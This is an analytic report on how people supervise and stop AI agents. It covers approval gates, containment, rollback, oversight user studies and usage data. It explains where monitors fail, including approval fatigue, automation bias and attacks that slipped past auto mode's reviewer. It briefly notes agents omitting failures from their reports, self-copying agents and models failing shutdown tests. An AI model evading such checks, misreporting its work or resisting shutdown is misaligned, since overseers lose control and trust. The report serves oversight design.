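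An abrupt stop can do more harm than the fault that prompted it. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a design for supervising agents written mainly at the bank Barclays, gives the example of a trading agent. If someone stops it between two trades, the first may expose the bank to a loss that the second would have offset. Stopping an agent that monitors risk could leave a whole trading desk unsupervised.

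### How many actions get through

An invented example shows why the timing of a stop matters. The subscription agent makes one mistaken cancellation every 2 seconds. The manager takes 40 seconds to notice and another 20 to reach the stop button, by which time the agent has made 30 cancellations. The button doesn't clear the agent's queue, so four more go through, for a total of 34.

In general, the number of actions is the delay divided by the time between actions, plus the number in the queue. The table applies this formula to other designs. In the versions with a gate, the agent must wait for approval before each batch of ten.

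| Design | Mistaken cancellations |
|---|---|
| Stop button, queue continues | 34 |
| Stop button that also clears the queue | 30 |
| Stop button, agent slowed to one cancellation every 10 seconds | 10 |
| Gate every ten; the manager approves each batch at once, unread | 20 |
| Gate every ten; she checks the results of the first batch before approving a second | 10 |
| Gate every ten; she spots the mistake on the first list | 0 |

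Even if the manager approves batches without reading them, the approval gate works better than the button here. When she notices the problem after 40 seconds, the agent is waiting for her to approve a third batch, and she only has to withhold approval. If she took two minutes to notice, the same habit would let 60 cancellations through.

Gates take up the manager's time. With 200 subscriptions, she would face 20 gates, which would take 20 minutes at a minute each. The cancellations themselves take less than seven minutes. Slowing the agent to one cancellation every 10 seconds would extend the job to about 33 minutes but require no decisions from her. For an overnight job, slowing the agent is probably the least burdensome protection available.

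### Containment in degrees

*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a framework written at IBM, describes a containment ladder for agents. The mildest step slows the agent by limiting how often it can use a tool. The next steps pause it and then cut it off from sensitive resources. In critical cases, a kill switch ends the run permanently. The agent can also drop into a restricted mode, such as read-only access. The subscription agent could then keep finding unused software while people investigated a bad cancellation.

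Wang, Singhal and colleagues propose different steps, meant to keep useful work going:

- The system collects more information about the agent and adds human checkpoints for risky decisions.
- The agent may finish its current task but not start new plans until someone has reviewed it.
- The agent loses some of its tools, or gets read-only versions of them.
- The agent continues in an isolated copy of its environment, where tools return realistic responses but do nothing.

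The second step suits the half-finished file transfer. The last step would let the company watch what the agent does next without risking another account, as long as the simulated responses are convincing.

Khan and colleagues also propose guarantees for stopping, which most of the frameworks above lack. A guarantee would specify the maximum time to halt, the probability of success and the conditions for recovery. In their example, a medical agent that tries to open a patient's record without consent must halt within 200 milliseconds at least 99.9% of the time. The subscription agent would rarely complete another cancellation in 200 milliseconds, but it would complete 30 while the manager notices and reacts. A fast halt therefore helps little unless software also detects the problem.

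Neither ladder has much evidence behind it. Khan and colleagues present a plan for validating theirs but no results. Wang, Singhal and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 scenarios. It detected 99.8% of the violations but scored only 0.58 on intervention, a measure of the share of attempts it blocked as they happened. Because a language model both generated the scenarios and scored the results, neither figure is strong evidence of how MI9 would perform in a live system. Still, detecting a violation is easier than stopping it in time, as the gap between the two figures illustrates.

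### Undoing what the agent did

Whether an action can be undone depends on who controls the thing it changed. The company can restore a spreadsheet from a saved copy. It can replace a closed account with a new one, perhaps at a higher price and without the old settings. It can't recover records that a vendor has erased or take back an email that the recipient has read.

Rollback tools mostly handle the first of these, and only partly. Claude Code saves checkpoints that a user can rewind to, but according to Anthropic's documentation, rewinding restores only files that Claude edited directly, not files changed by commands it ran. A user who doesn't know this may rewind, see some files return to normal, and assume the rest did too.

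Related actions also have to be undone together. To retire a storage service, the subscription agent moves the files, closes the account and updates the budget. Google Cloud has proposed "undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions into groups that a person can reverse as a unit. The actions would have to be undone in reverse order, because the files can't return until the account is open again. If the vendor refuses to reopen it, reversing the other two steps would make things worse, so an undo button needs to check that every step can be reversed before reversing any of them.

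An action that nobody can undo has to be stopped before it takes effect. The company could have the agent schedule each cancellation for 30 days later, or suspend accounts instead of deleting them. Claude Code's default rules take a different approach. They block the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, but let it delete jobs that it created itself. Whether the agent created something is a good rough test, since people are less likely to depend on something that it made an hour ago.

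### From the chip to the password

Someone outside the company may also need to stop the agent. *AI Kill Switches*, an explainer by Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues, describes levels at which a shutdown can act, from chips and data centers to the network and the software that lets a model take actions. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have the technical means to act but may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. The action at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network operator can block one address or cut the connections between many.

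The table applies this idea to the subscription agent, assuming it uses a commercial model in the cloud. It adds a row for passwords, which the company controls most directly.

| Level | Narrow action | Broad action | Who could do it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data center | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect the data center | Data center operator | The model on other machines |
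| Network | Block one address | Cut many connections | The company, its cloud host or a network provider | Jobs already running elsewhere |
| Access to the model | Suspend the company's account | Withdraw the model from everyone | The model's developer or a cloud reseller | Scheduled jobs that need no model |
| Harness | End one run | Block the harness everywhere | The company or the harness's maker | Subagents in other harnesses |
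| Passwords | Revoke access to one vendor | Revoke all of the agent's access | The company and its vendors | Requests that vendors have accepted |

The controls in the higher rows are a poor way to stop one agent. Disconnecting a chip would probably just move the model's work to another one, and disconnecting the data center would interrupt service for thousands of unrelated customers. These controls matter more if an agent has copied itself to machines that its deployer doesn't control, where there may be no password to revoke.

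### Redesigning each part of the agent

If an agent cancels a program that the accountants need every January, stopping the agent ends only that run. Someone has to change the system to keep the same mistake from happening the next night. Anthropic describes each of an agent's four parts as a potential point of oversight, and a company can use the same division to decide where to make the repair.

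| Part | Possible change | Who can make it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Train it to ask when a program may have seasonal uses | The developer | It may still fail to ask, and the change affects other customers |
| Harness | Require approval unless a program has been idle for 13 months | The deployer | The rule misses software that people need every two years |
| Tools | Replace immediate cancellation with a 30-day notice | The deployer or the tool's maker | The agent may cancel by email instead |
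| Environment | Remove the passwords for accounting software | The deployer | The agent can no longer find savings there |

The agent's memory may also need correcting. If it has stored the conclusion that 90 idle days means "unused", it could keep proposing the same cancellation under the new rule. Feng and colleagues suggest that regulators require that users be able to inspect and edit agents' memories. The manager could then correct that entry herself.

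The company should probably start with the tools and environment, because those changes take effect quickly and don't depend on the model's judgment. Retraining is worthwhile for mistakes that no rule covers, but the deployer can't do it alone. A better-trained model can also still do damage through a tool with too much power.

A redesign can also break something that used to work. After outside testers found attacks that got past auto mode's reviewing model, Anthropic gave that model more information about its surroundings. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The change was clearly worthwhile, but the new misses could be found only by rerunning the old tests.

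### What is mature and what is not

Developers can already install approval gates, saved pauses and deny rules from several suppliers. Plan review is newer but already in use at more than one company. The suppliers' documentation describes how these controls should behave and includes warnings about how a careless installation can fail. Rollback works for files inside one product but much less well beyond it. Containment ladders combine familiar techniques, but there is still little evidence that a whole ladder works.

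Methods for stopping many cooperating agents are the least developed. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) calls for reliable tracking of every process that an agent has started or delegated to others, along with safe ways to resume if the stop proves unwarranted. No one has yet built such a system at scale. If each agent starts three others, down to three levels below the first, there are 40 agents in total. If the tracking misses one of the three that the first agent started, it also loses the 12 agents below that one.

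Some products already limit what subagents can do. Claude Code's auto mode reviews a delegated task before the subagent starts, then applies the parent's rules to each of the subagent's actions, even if its own settings are looser. Wang, Singhal and colleagues propose that withdrawing a permission from one agent should also withdraw it from the agents below, and that delegated permissions should expire. Expiry is especially useful because it works even when nobody knows that a subagent exists, but it covers only access that the company granted. If the subscription agent has asked a vendor's agent to close an account, the vendor's agent uses the vendor's passwords, and the company can only ask the vendor to stop it.

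## Experiments on people supervising agents and agents given new instructions

An approval gate stops a mistaken cancellation only if the manager notices the mistake. Researchers have studied how often people notice such mistakes by having them supervise agents whose errors the researchers already know about. Others have tested how a new instruction halfway through a task affects a model's work.

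### Reviewing a plan

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people recruited online supervised an agent through six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. The agent, which ran on the older OpenAI model GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out one action at a time. Three of the six plans had flaws. One group could edit the plan, another could correct the actions, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

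In the two groups that could not edit the plans, between 79% and 97% of participants, depending on the task, trusted a flawed plan to give a correct result. Editing didn't make people better at judging the plans, since trust matched a plan's quality only about half the time in every group.

Editing could fix one kind of flaw. The plan for a currency exchange put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so the task always failed unless someone split the step. It succeeded for 10% to 13% of the people who could edit the plan. But editing also made good plans worse. The agent set an alarm correctly for 89% to 95% of participants in the groups that did not edit its plan and for 75% to 82% in the groups that could edit it.

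Correcting actions helped most with a trip to Japan, where the plan was right but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't fit the request. The success rate was 22% to 23% with corrections and 3% to 6% without. Over all six errands, the groups' success rates ranged from 47% to 56%, with no reliable difference between them. Supervising the agent also took more mental effort and lowered people's confidence. Those who supervised both stages needed about ten minutes more than the planned half hour.

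These results weaken the case for relying on plan review alone. A plan can read well and still be wrong, so the finance manager should compare the twelve proposed cancellations with a source the agent didn't write, such as the accountants' list of the software they need.

### Checking finished work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave each of 36 people a coding agent and six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and in the other two contained a silent defect, one that the check did not catch. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

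Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of that difference is the time a repair takes.

Few of the misses came from skipping the review. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required check, but in 23 they did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. One defect left refunds out of a customer's balance. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it.

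People fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so this evidence is weak.

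A useful check on the subscription agent would test for a specific mistake. For example, the manager could pick a program that people use once a year and see whether it is on the list. She would learn much less by asking the agent whether it is sure.

### Automation bias and Green's objection

Concern about automation bias is part of a wider worry that Dissanayake and colleagues trace to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". Bainbridge argued that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the practice they need to step in when the automation fails. Later studies found that people monitor reliable automation less closely.

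In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students performed simulated flight tasks, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid made errors of omission, missing events that it failed to flag, and errors of commission, following its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Students without the aid monitored better. The manager would make the first kind of error if she overlooked a duplicate subscription because the agent hadn't listed it, and the second if she approved a cancellation while the login page in front of her showed that someone had used the program yesterday.

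Ben Green used findings like these to make a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people cannot perform the checks the policies assign to them. In Green's view, the policies then do harm because they make faulty algorithms look legitimate without fixing them. Green would have agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before relying on the algorithm.

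Defenders of oversight can reply that people would do better with clearer information or fewer decisions. Both replies have some support, but less than a designer might hope.

### Whether better displays help

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and lists each step it takes. In one task of the first study, people asked how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it, and only three people noticed.

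The second study compared three types of summary of the agent's work. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between summary types, so the ranking is tentative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, which may be why the flowchart did worst.

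The researchers then built the list into the full record of steps and tested it against the standard display. People who spotted an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the standard one. But the published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. When they missed one, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the standard one. Twelve people are too few to settle whether this pattern is real, but if it is, the added confidence in wrong answers outweighs the benefit of saving about 40 seconds.

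In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested approval prompts on 80 unpaid volunteers. Each volunteer answered 12 requests from an agent, half of which would break a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file with an ordinary name, and only its earlier steps show that it built the file from raw invoice rows. Each volunteer saw the requests in one of four displays.

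| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

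Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance, because the estimate ranges from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of these two displays, so organizing the facts gave no visible advantage in those cases.

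If the same rates held for 1,000 requests, ten of them unsafe, replacing the short description with the consequence display would stop about three more unsafe requests. Reviewers would also refuse about 58 more safe requests and spend nearly five more hours reviewing.

The consequence display also depends on software that traces where each file came from. In a separate test, that software detected 89% of violations, so a reviewer would get no warning about the other 11%. When Hossain and colleagues let the software block actions itself, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. For restrictions precise enough for software to check, automatic blocking looks more promising than redesigning the prompt again.

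### Whether fewer decisions help

Principle 10 of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* favors decisions at chosen points over approval of every action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three ways of asking for permission, using 113 participants who did not work in software. Each participant supervised an AI agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

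One group approved every action. A second group answered only the requests that an AI model passed on to them. A third group set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| Design | Prompts per person | Excess actions blocked | Excess actions approved when asked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% | 40% | 142 seconds |
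| Model reviews first | 10.0 | 54% | 46% | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | 40% | 67% | 129 seconds |

The model showed people in that group all seven excess actions, so they had fewer distractions and could refuse each one. They still approved slightly more of them than people who answered all 18 prompts. Participants who set standing rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, so most decisions came back to them, and they then approved two thirds of the excess actions they saw. They rated their control about as highly as the other groups did. "Never" rules blocked all 31 excess actions they covered.

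Two features of the study weaken the result. Some of the excess actions were hardly mistakes, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which between 84% and 100% of each group approved. Yan also assigned later recruits only to the group with standing rules, so assignment was not fully random. Still, reducing the number of prompts did not by itself make people more careful. A rule helped when it left nothing to decide, such as one barring the agent from the legal department's software.

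Green's objection mostly holds up against these replies, but "cannot" is too strong, since Hossain's volunteers refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the shortest prompt. In the earlier off-switch example, their error rates would make waiting for approval worth 5.1 with that prompt and 5.9 with the consequence display, compared with 4 for acting at once. Weak checking is better than none if the company doesn't mistake it for strong checking. The company could also easily gather the evidence Green demands on a small scale, by mixing a few dummy requests to cancel essential software into the manager's queue and counting how many she refuses.

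### When the instructions change midway

A manager who does notice a problem may want to redirect the agent. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can cope with being redirected, mainly using three fairly small open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers measured the usual length of a model's reasoning on a math or programming problem, then interrupted the model at points from 10% to 90% of the way through.

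They tried three kinds of interruption:

- **An order to answer at once.** Accuracy was generally lower the earlier the order came. On hard problems the models often went on reasoning inside the answer, which grew to as much as ten times its normal length.
- **A request to hurry.** On easy problems this did little harm. On hard ones, some models gave up reasoning almost immediately, and accuracy fell by up to 30%.
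- **A correction to the problem.** Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late.

In one programming problem, a correction changed the lowest possible score from 0 to 1. The model noticed the conflict with the original wording and began to doubt the correction. Such doubt accounted for roughly 80% of the errors after corrections that came 30% of the way through. Wu and colleagues then added a sentence, in the model's voice, stating that it had verified that the correction came from the user. This removed the problem on easier math and reduced it on harder math and programming. With that sentence, accepting a correction usually took less computation than starting again.

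The remedy doesn't protect against an attacker who can insert text at the same point, since the attacker could add the same sentence. A model should question some corrections, because one that accepts them all is easy to hijack. The harness should establish who sent an instruction so that the model doesn't have to infer it.

These experiments covered single answers, while an agent usually receives a new instruction between steps. Wu and colleagues also couldn't properly test closed commercial models, because outside programs can't interrupt their reasoning. The exact losses may therefore not carry over to the subscription agent. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) cites newer benchmarks as a sign that testers can measure interruptibility in whole agents too.

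The user studies add a little evidence about agents. Two people in the aquarium task asked Magentic-UI for the prices local residents pay, but it did not manage this for both. In the study by He and colleagues, participants specified an action themselves 445 times and gave the agent written feedback 254 times. People who know exactly what they want may find it easier to take over a step than to explain it.

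### When the agent leaves out an obstacle

People can redirect an agent to fix a problem only if they know about it. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, one participant used Magentic-UI to order a pizza and two side dishes. The log listed all three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. In the second study, one participant preferred the list of requirements and assumptions because, unlike the other two summaries, it showed what the agent could not find.

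If the subscription agent couldn't open the login records for January and didn't report it, its list of unused software would still look complete, and the manager would have no reason to question it. The company could instruct the agent to report every file it failed to open. It would be safer for the harness to record failed requests and show them beside the list, because that doesn't depend on the model to report its own failures.

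Some models have also failed to comply with shutdown in tests.

### How far laboratory results carry over

The main advantage of a laboratory task is that the researcher knows where every error is. A company's approval log records which requests a manager accepted, but not which of those she should have refused. The researcher can also give different people the same errors, and so compare displays or rules fairly.

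The error rates themselves are less useful outside the laboratory. In most of these studies, between a third and two thirds of the cases contained an error, far more than a company would tolerate from a working agent, so participants had reason to stay alert. One of Dissanayake's participants suspected "a trap in the questions" after failing a task and checked more thoroughly. But another put in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant, and nobody in these studies risked their own money or files. It's hard to say whether the frequent errors increased participants' vigilance more than the low stakes reduced it.

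The sessions were also short. Yan's took about 11 minutes and Hossain's about 20, while approval fatigue may take weeks to develop. Workplaces add other pressures. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to deliver something.

Most of the experiments also fix when a person reviews the agent. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that developers also set limits before a run, plan with the agent and watch it work. A manager who had already removed the agent's access to accounting software might do badly in an approval experiment but still run a safe system.

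*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes measuring detection, time, mental load, the quality of an intervention and the recovery afterwards. The user studies provide much more evidence about detection than about recovery. None tested whether someone who stopped an agent halfway through moving a department's files could get the files back in order, or whether one person could do that while supervising ten other agents.

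## What the record of everyday use shows

Unlike those short experiments, the records held by companies that sell agents cover months of people doing their own work, with something to lose. The drawback is that nobody marked the agent's mistakes in advance.

### How Anthropic measured oversight

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives detailed figures on both approval and interruption. One source is Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish and analyzed samples of 500,000 sessions, interruptions and completed turns. The other source is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message) that customers' own agents made through the company's public programming interface. Anthropic can't reliably link these calls into sessions, so it sees each action without the rest of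 the session.

To protect users' privacy, Anthropic's researchers had Claude classify the material instead of reading it themselves. They checked its classifications against internal data where they could.

Anthropic measures a turn from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which is easy to watch, but the longest turns are harder to watch. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

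### Approving more and interrupting more

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

The two trends are compatible because refusing a request at a prompt doesn't count as an interruption. A user who is asked to approve every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once users turn the prompts off, interrupting becomes their main way to stop a mistake. Suppose the finance manager spends her first week answering twelve prompts a night and refuses the one about the legal department's software. A month later, she lets the agent run, sees the same software come up and interrupts. She made the same judgment both times, but only the second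 counts toward the interruption rate.

Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is reasonable because users must be watching to interrupt. But the rise doesn't show that experienced users supervise more closely overall, since nobody knows how many of the other 91% of turns had anyone watching. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input anyway.

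Some of the difference may also come from comparing different people. The approval figures cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users were probably unusual from the start. The two rates are also group averages, so the users who approve everything may not be the ones who interrupt.

Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This figure isn't directly comparable with the other group's, which is per turn. Still, interventions can fall because the agent has improved, and a rise doesn't necessarily mean better oversight.

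Customers' agents have less human involvement in harder tasks. Claude labeled 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks as having some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. One likely reason for the gap is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

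### When the agent stops itself

Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Code users interrupted only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones, while Claude checked in about twice as often. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification on 16.4% of turns. These figures come from Anthropic's reply to a request for information on agent security from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

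Claude also sorted the reasons for both kinds of stop. The table gives the common ones, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
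| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Many of the interruptions were redirections, which supports the frameworks that call for more than an off switch. Claude stopped mostly to get the task right, and it sought approval for an action in only about one in nine stops.

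Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask needless questions or fail to stop at the right moments, and that features such as Plan Mode affect how often it asks. An agent asks when it registers uncertainty, so it can miss dangerous mistakes when it is sure it is right. If the login records show no activity for ninety days, the subscription agent may cancel a program without asking, even though the accountants need it in January. Training an agent to ask is worthwhile, but it can't replace a fixed rule for irreversible actions.

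### Whether the interruptions were right

A log records that someone interrupted an agent, and sometimes why, but not what would have happened otherwise. A user who corrects Claude may be wrong, and one who stops a slow run may do so a minute before it would have finished. A company could find out by copying the environment at the moment of interruption, letting the agent carry on in the copy, and comparing the results. That would be feasible for code but much harder for a negotiation with a software vendor.

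Unnoticed mistakes leave even less trace. If the manager never learns that the agent cancelled the wrong program, her records show no interruptions, just as they would if nothing had gone wrong.

It is also unclear whether Claude Code's users are typical of people who use agents. They mostly write software, which they can test before release. Anthropic points out that checking an agent's work in finance, law or medicine may take considerable effort, so users there may come to trust it more slowly or supervise it differently. Software engineering also made up nearly half of the tool calls from customers' agents, and no other field exceeded a few percent. A later Anthropic analysis covers about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people, up to April 2026, but it too is limited to Claude Code. The company says Claude Code's users average 20 hours a week, whereas the finance manager looks at a list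 of subscriptions once a month.

### How often people approve

Anthropic initially reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, took this as proof that human review wasn't working. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove approval fatigue, since a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users reject plans far more often, which is somewhat better evidence.

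Users' settings are more telling, because many users have removed some or all of the prompts. The 97% therefore describes only the prompts that people still see. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

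The most direct evidence of fatigue comes from a study that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the timing of the dangerous prompt wasn't random, some of that drop could reflect differences between the testers who got it early and those who got it late.

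Hossain's volunteers did much better than the testers here, refusing 45% of unsafe requests even with the shortest description. Half of the requests they saw were unsafe, whereas each tester met one dangerous command among many routine ones. The studies differ in other ways, but the gap is consistent with people looking less carefully when problems are rare. This suggests that the earlier experiments, even those with poor results, may overstate how well human reviewers perform. However, the testers may also have been less careful because they were not protecting their own files.

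### Remedies proposed to NIST

Three companies that sell agents addressed the problem in their replies to NIST's request. Anthropic calls it "consent fatigue" and expects it to worsen as agents take hundreds of actions per session and direct several sub-agents at once. It proposes shifting oversight toward reviewing plans, having the model say when it is uncertain, and flagging irreversible actions, while keeping approval of single actions where that still helps. It adds that plan review works only if plans stay short enough to read.

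Asking for approval only before irreversible actions could greatly reduce the number of prompts. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so 1,000 typical actions would produce about eight prompts. The reduction would be smaller for the subscription agent, because its task is to close accounts. The company would also have to decide what counts as irreversible, and Anthropic acknowledges that this often depends on information the model doesn't have.

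Microsoft's reply similarly argues that only actions with a high impact or an uncertain outcome should go to a human reviewer. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and browser, goes further into how to select them. In its reply, published as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, the company suggests three lines of research:

- **Risk thresholds.** The user sets a tolerance, and the agent asks only when it estimates that an action exceeds it.
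- **Learned preferences.** The system uses a person's past approvals to predict when it needs to ask.
- **Periodic summaries.** The user regularly gets an overview of actions taken, their risks and the decisions made about them.

A threshold is only as reliable as the agent's estimate of the risk. For example, an agent that doesn't know about January would rate the accountants' program as low-risk and cancel it without asking.

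Learning from past approvals looks like the riskiest of the three. If the manager was tired and approved 200 cancellations without reading them, the system would learn to stop showing them to her. A safer version would learn only from decisions that someone had checked, or from people who had recently rejected fake requests planted as a test.

Summaries save people from constant interruptions, but they arrive after the agent has acted, so they suit actions that the company can reverse. They can also mislead, and Google DeepMind researchers have warned of attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to exploit a reviewer's automation bias.

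Li and colleagues also want a layer of ordinary program code that blocks forbidden actions whatever the model produces, for example by limiting how many payments or deletions an agent can make in a given period. A cap of five cancellations a night would limit the subscription agent even if the manager approved everything. This seems the soundest of Perplexity's suggestions, because it doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

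### What happened when a model took over the reviewing

Anthropic responded to the prompts with auto mode, an automated reviewer. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it in March as a safer alternative to skipping permissions, and since August 14 it has been the default for new sessions on several Anthropic plans. The February figures therefore describe an earlier version of the product, in which new users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

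In the study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only 6 that auto mode had let through, so adding their review would have raised its catch rate by about half a percentage point, to 89.6%.

That is a large difference, although Anthropic published it to justify a change to its product. The commands were also obviously dangerous, so they suited a checker that looks for destructive acts. Cancelling a subscription that somebody needs looks routine, and the reviewing model has no more information about January than the agent does.

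Records of real work support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and those who chose the newer auto mode may have had different habits or safer projects, so the mode itself may account for only part of the gap.

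Auto mode stops more dangerous commands than inattentive reviewers do, but it decides most cases without asking a person, which is a drawback for anyone who wants people to keep the ability to reject an action. The user can still interrupt or switch modes, and the agent asks the user a question if it can't make progress. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This division of labor is sensible if people read the few requests that remain, but Yan's experiment suggests that reducing the number of requests isn't enough to make people read them.

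### What thirty products document

All of these figures come from products that have a way to interrupt the agent. To learn how common such controls are, Staufer, Feng and colleagues examined 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025, in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026). They started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that were publicly available, needed little setup and could act with some independence. Each product also had to attract substantial public interest or come from a major developer.

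Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, and at least one other person reviewed every entry. One field covered emergency stops, and another covered which actions need approval. The researchers wrote "none found" when they could find no public information and "none" when they could confirm that a feature didn't exist. They read documentation and looked at some interfaces but did not test how the agents behaved.

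Twenty of the 30 products had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four had no documented stop option even though they run autonomously: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. The paper doesn't discuss the other six under this heading. Breeze does require approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically, for instance when a record changes, can run in the background without approval.

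The type of product makes a large difference to what a user can do.

| Type | Products | Approval | Stepping in during a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | Command-line tools for developers ask before sensitive steps such as editing files or running commands | Three chat assistants work turn by turn and wait for the next message |
| Browser agents | 5 | Mostly only for high-risk steps such as logging in or paying | Two offer no easy way to steer the agent before it finishes |
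| Business platforms | 13 | The customer sets the rules when building the agent | Six run on triggers with no person involved; some can only stop all agents at once |

Perplexity's Comet is one of the two browser agents that users can't easily steer. Staufer and colleagues contrast Comet, which proceeds on its own once it has a task, with ChatGPT Agent, which asks for approval before sensitive operations. In March 2026, a little over two months after the Index's cutoff date, Perplexity was advising NIST on how to involve users in security-sensitive decisions. Comet may have changed since the cutoff, but the contrast between its design and Perplexity's advice is a reason to check what a company ships as well as what it recommends.

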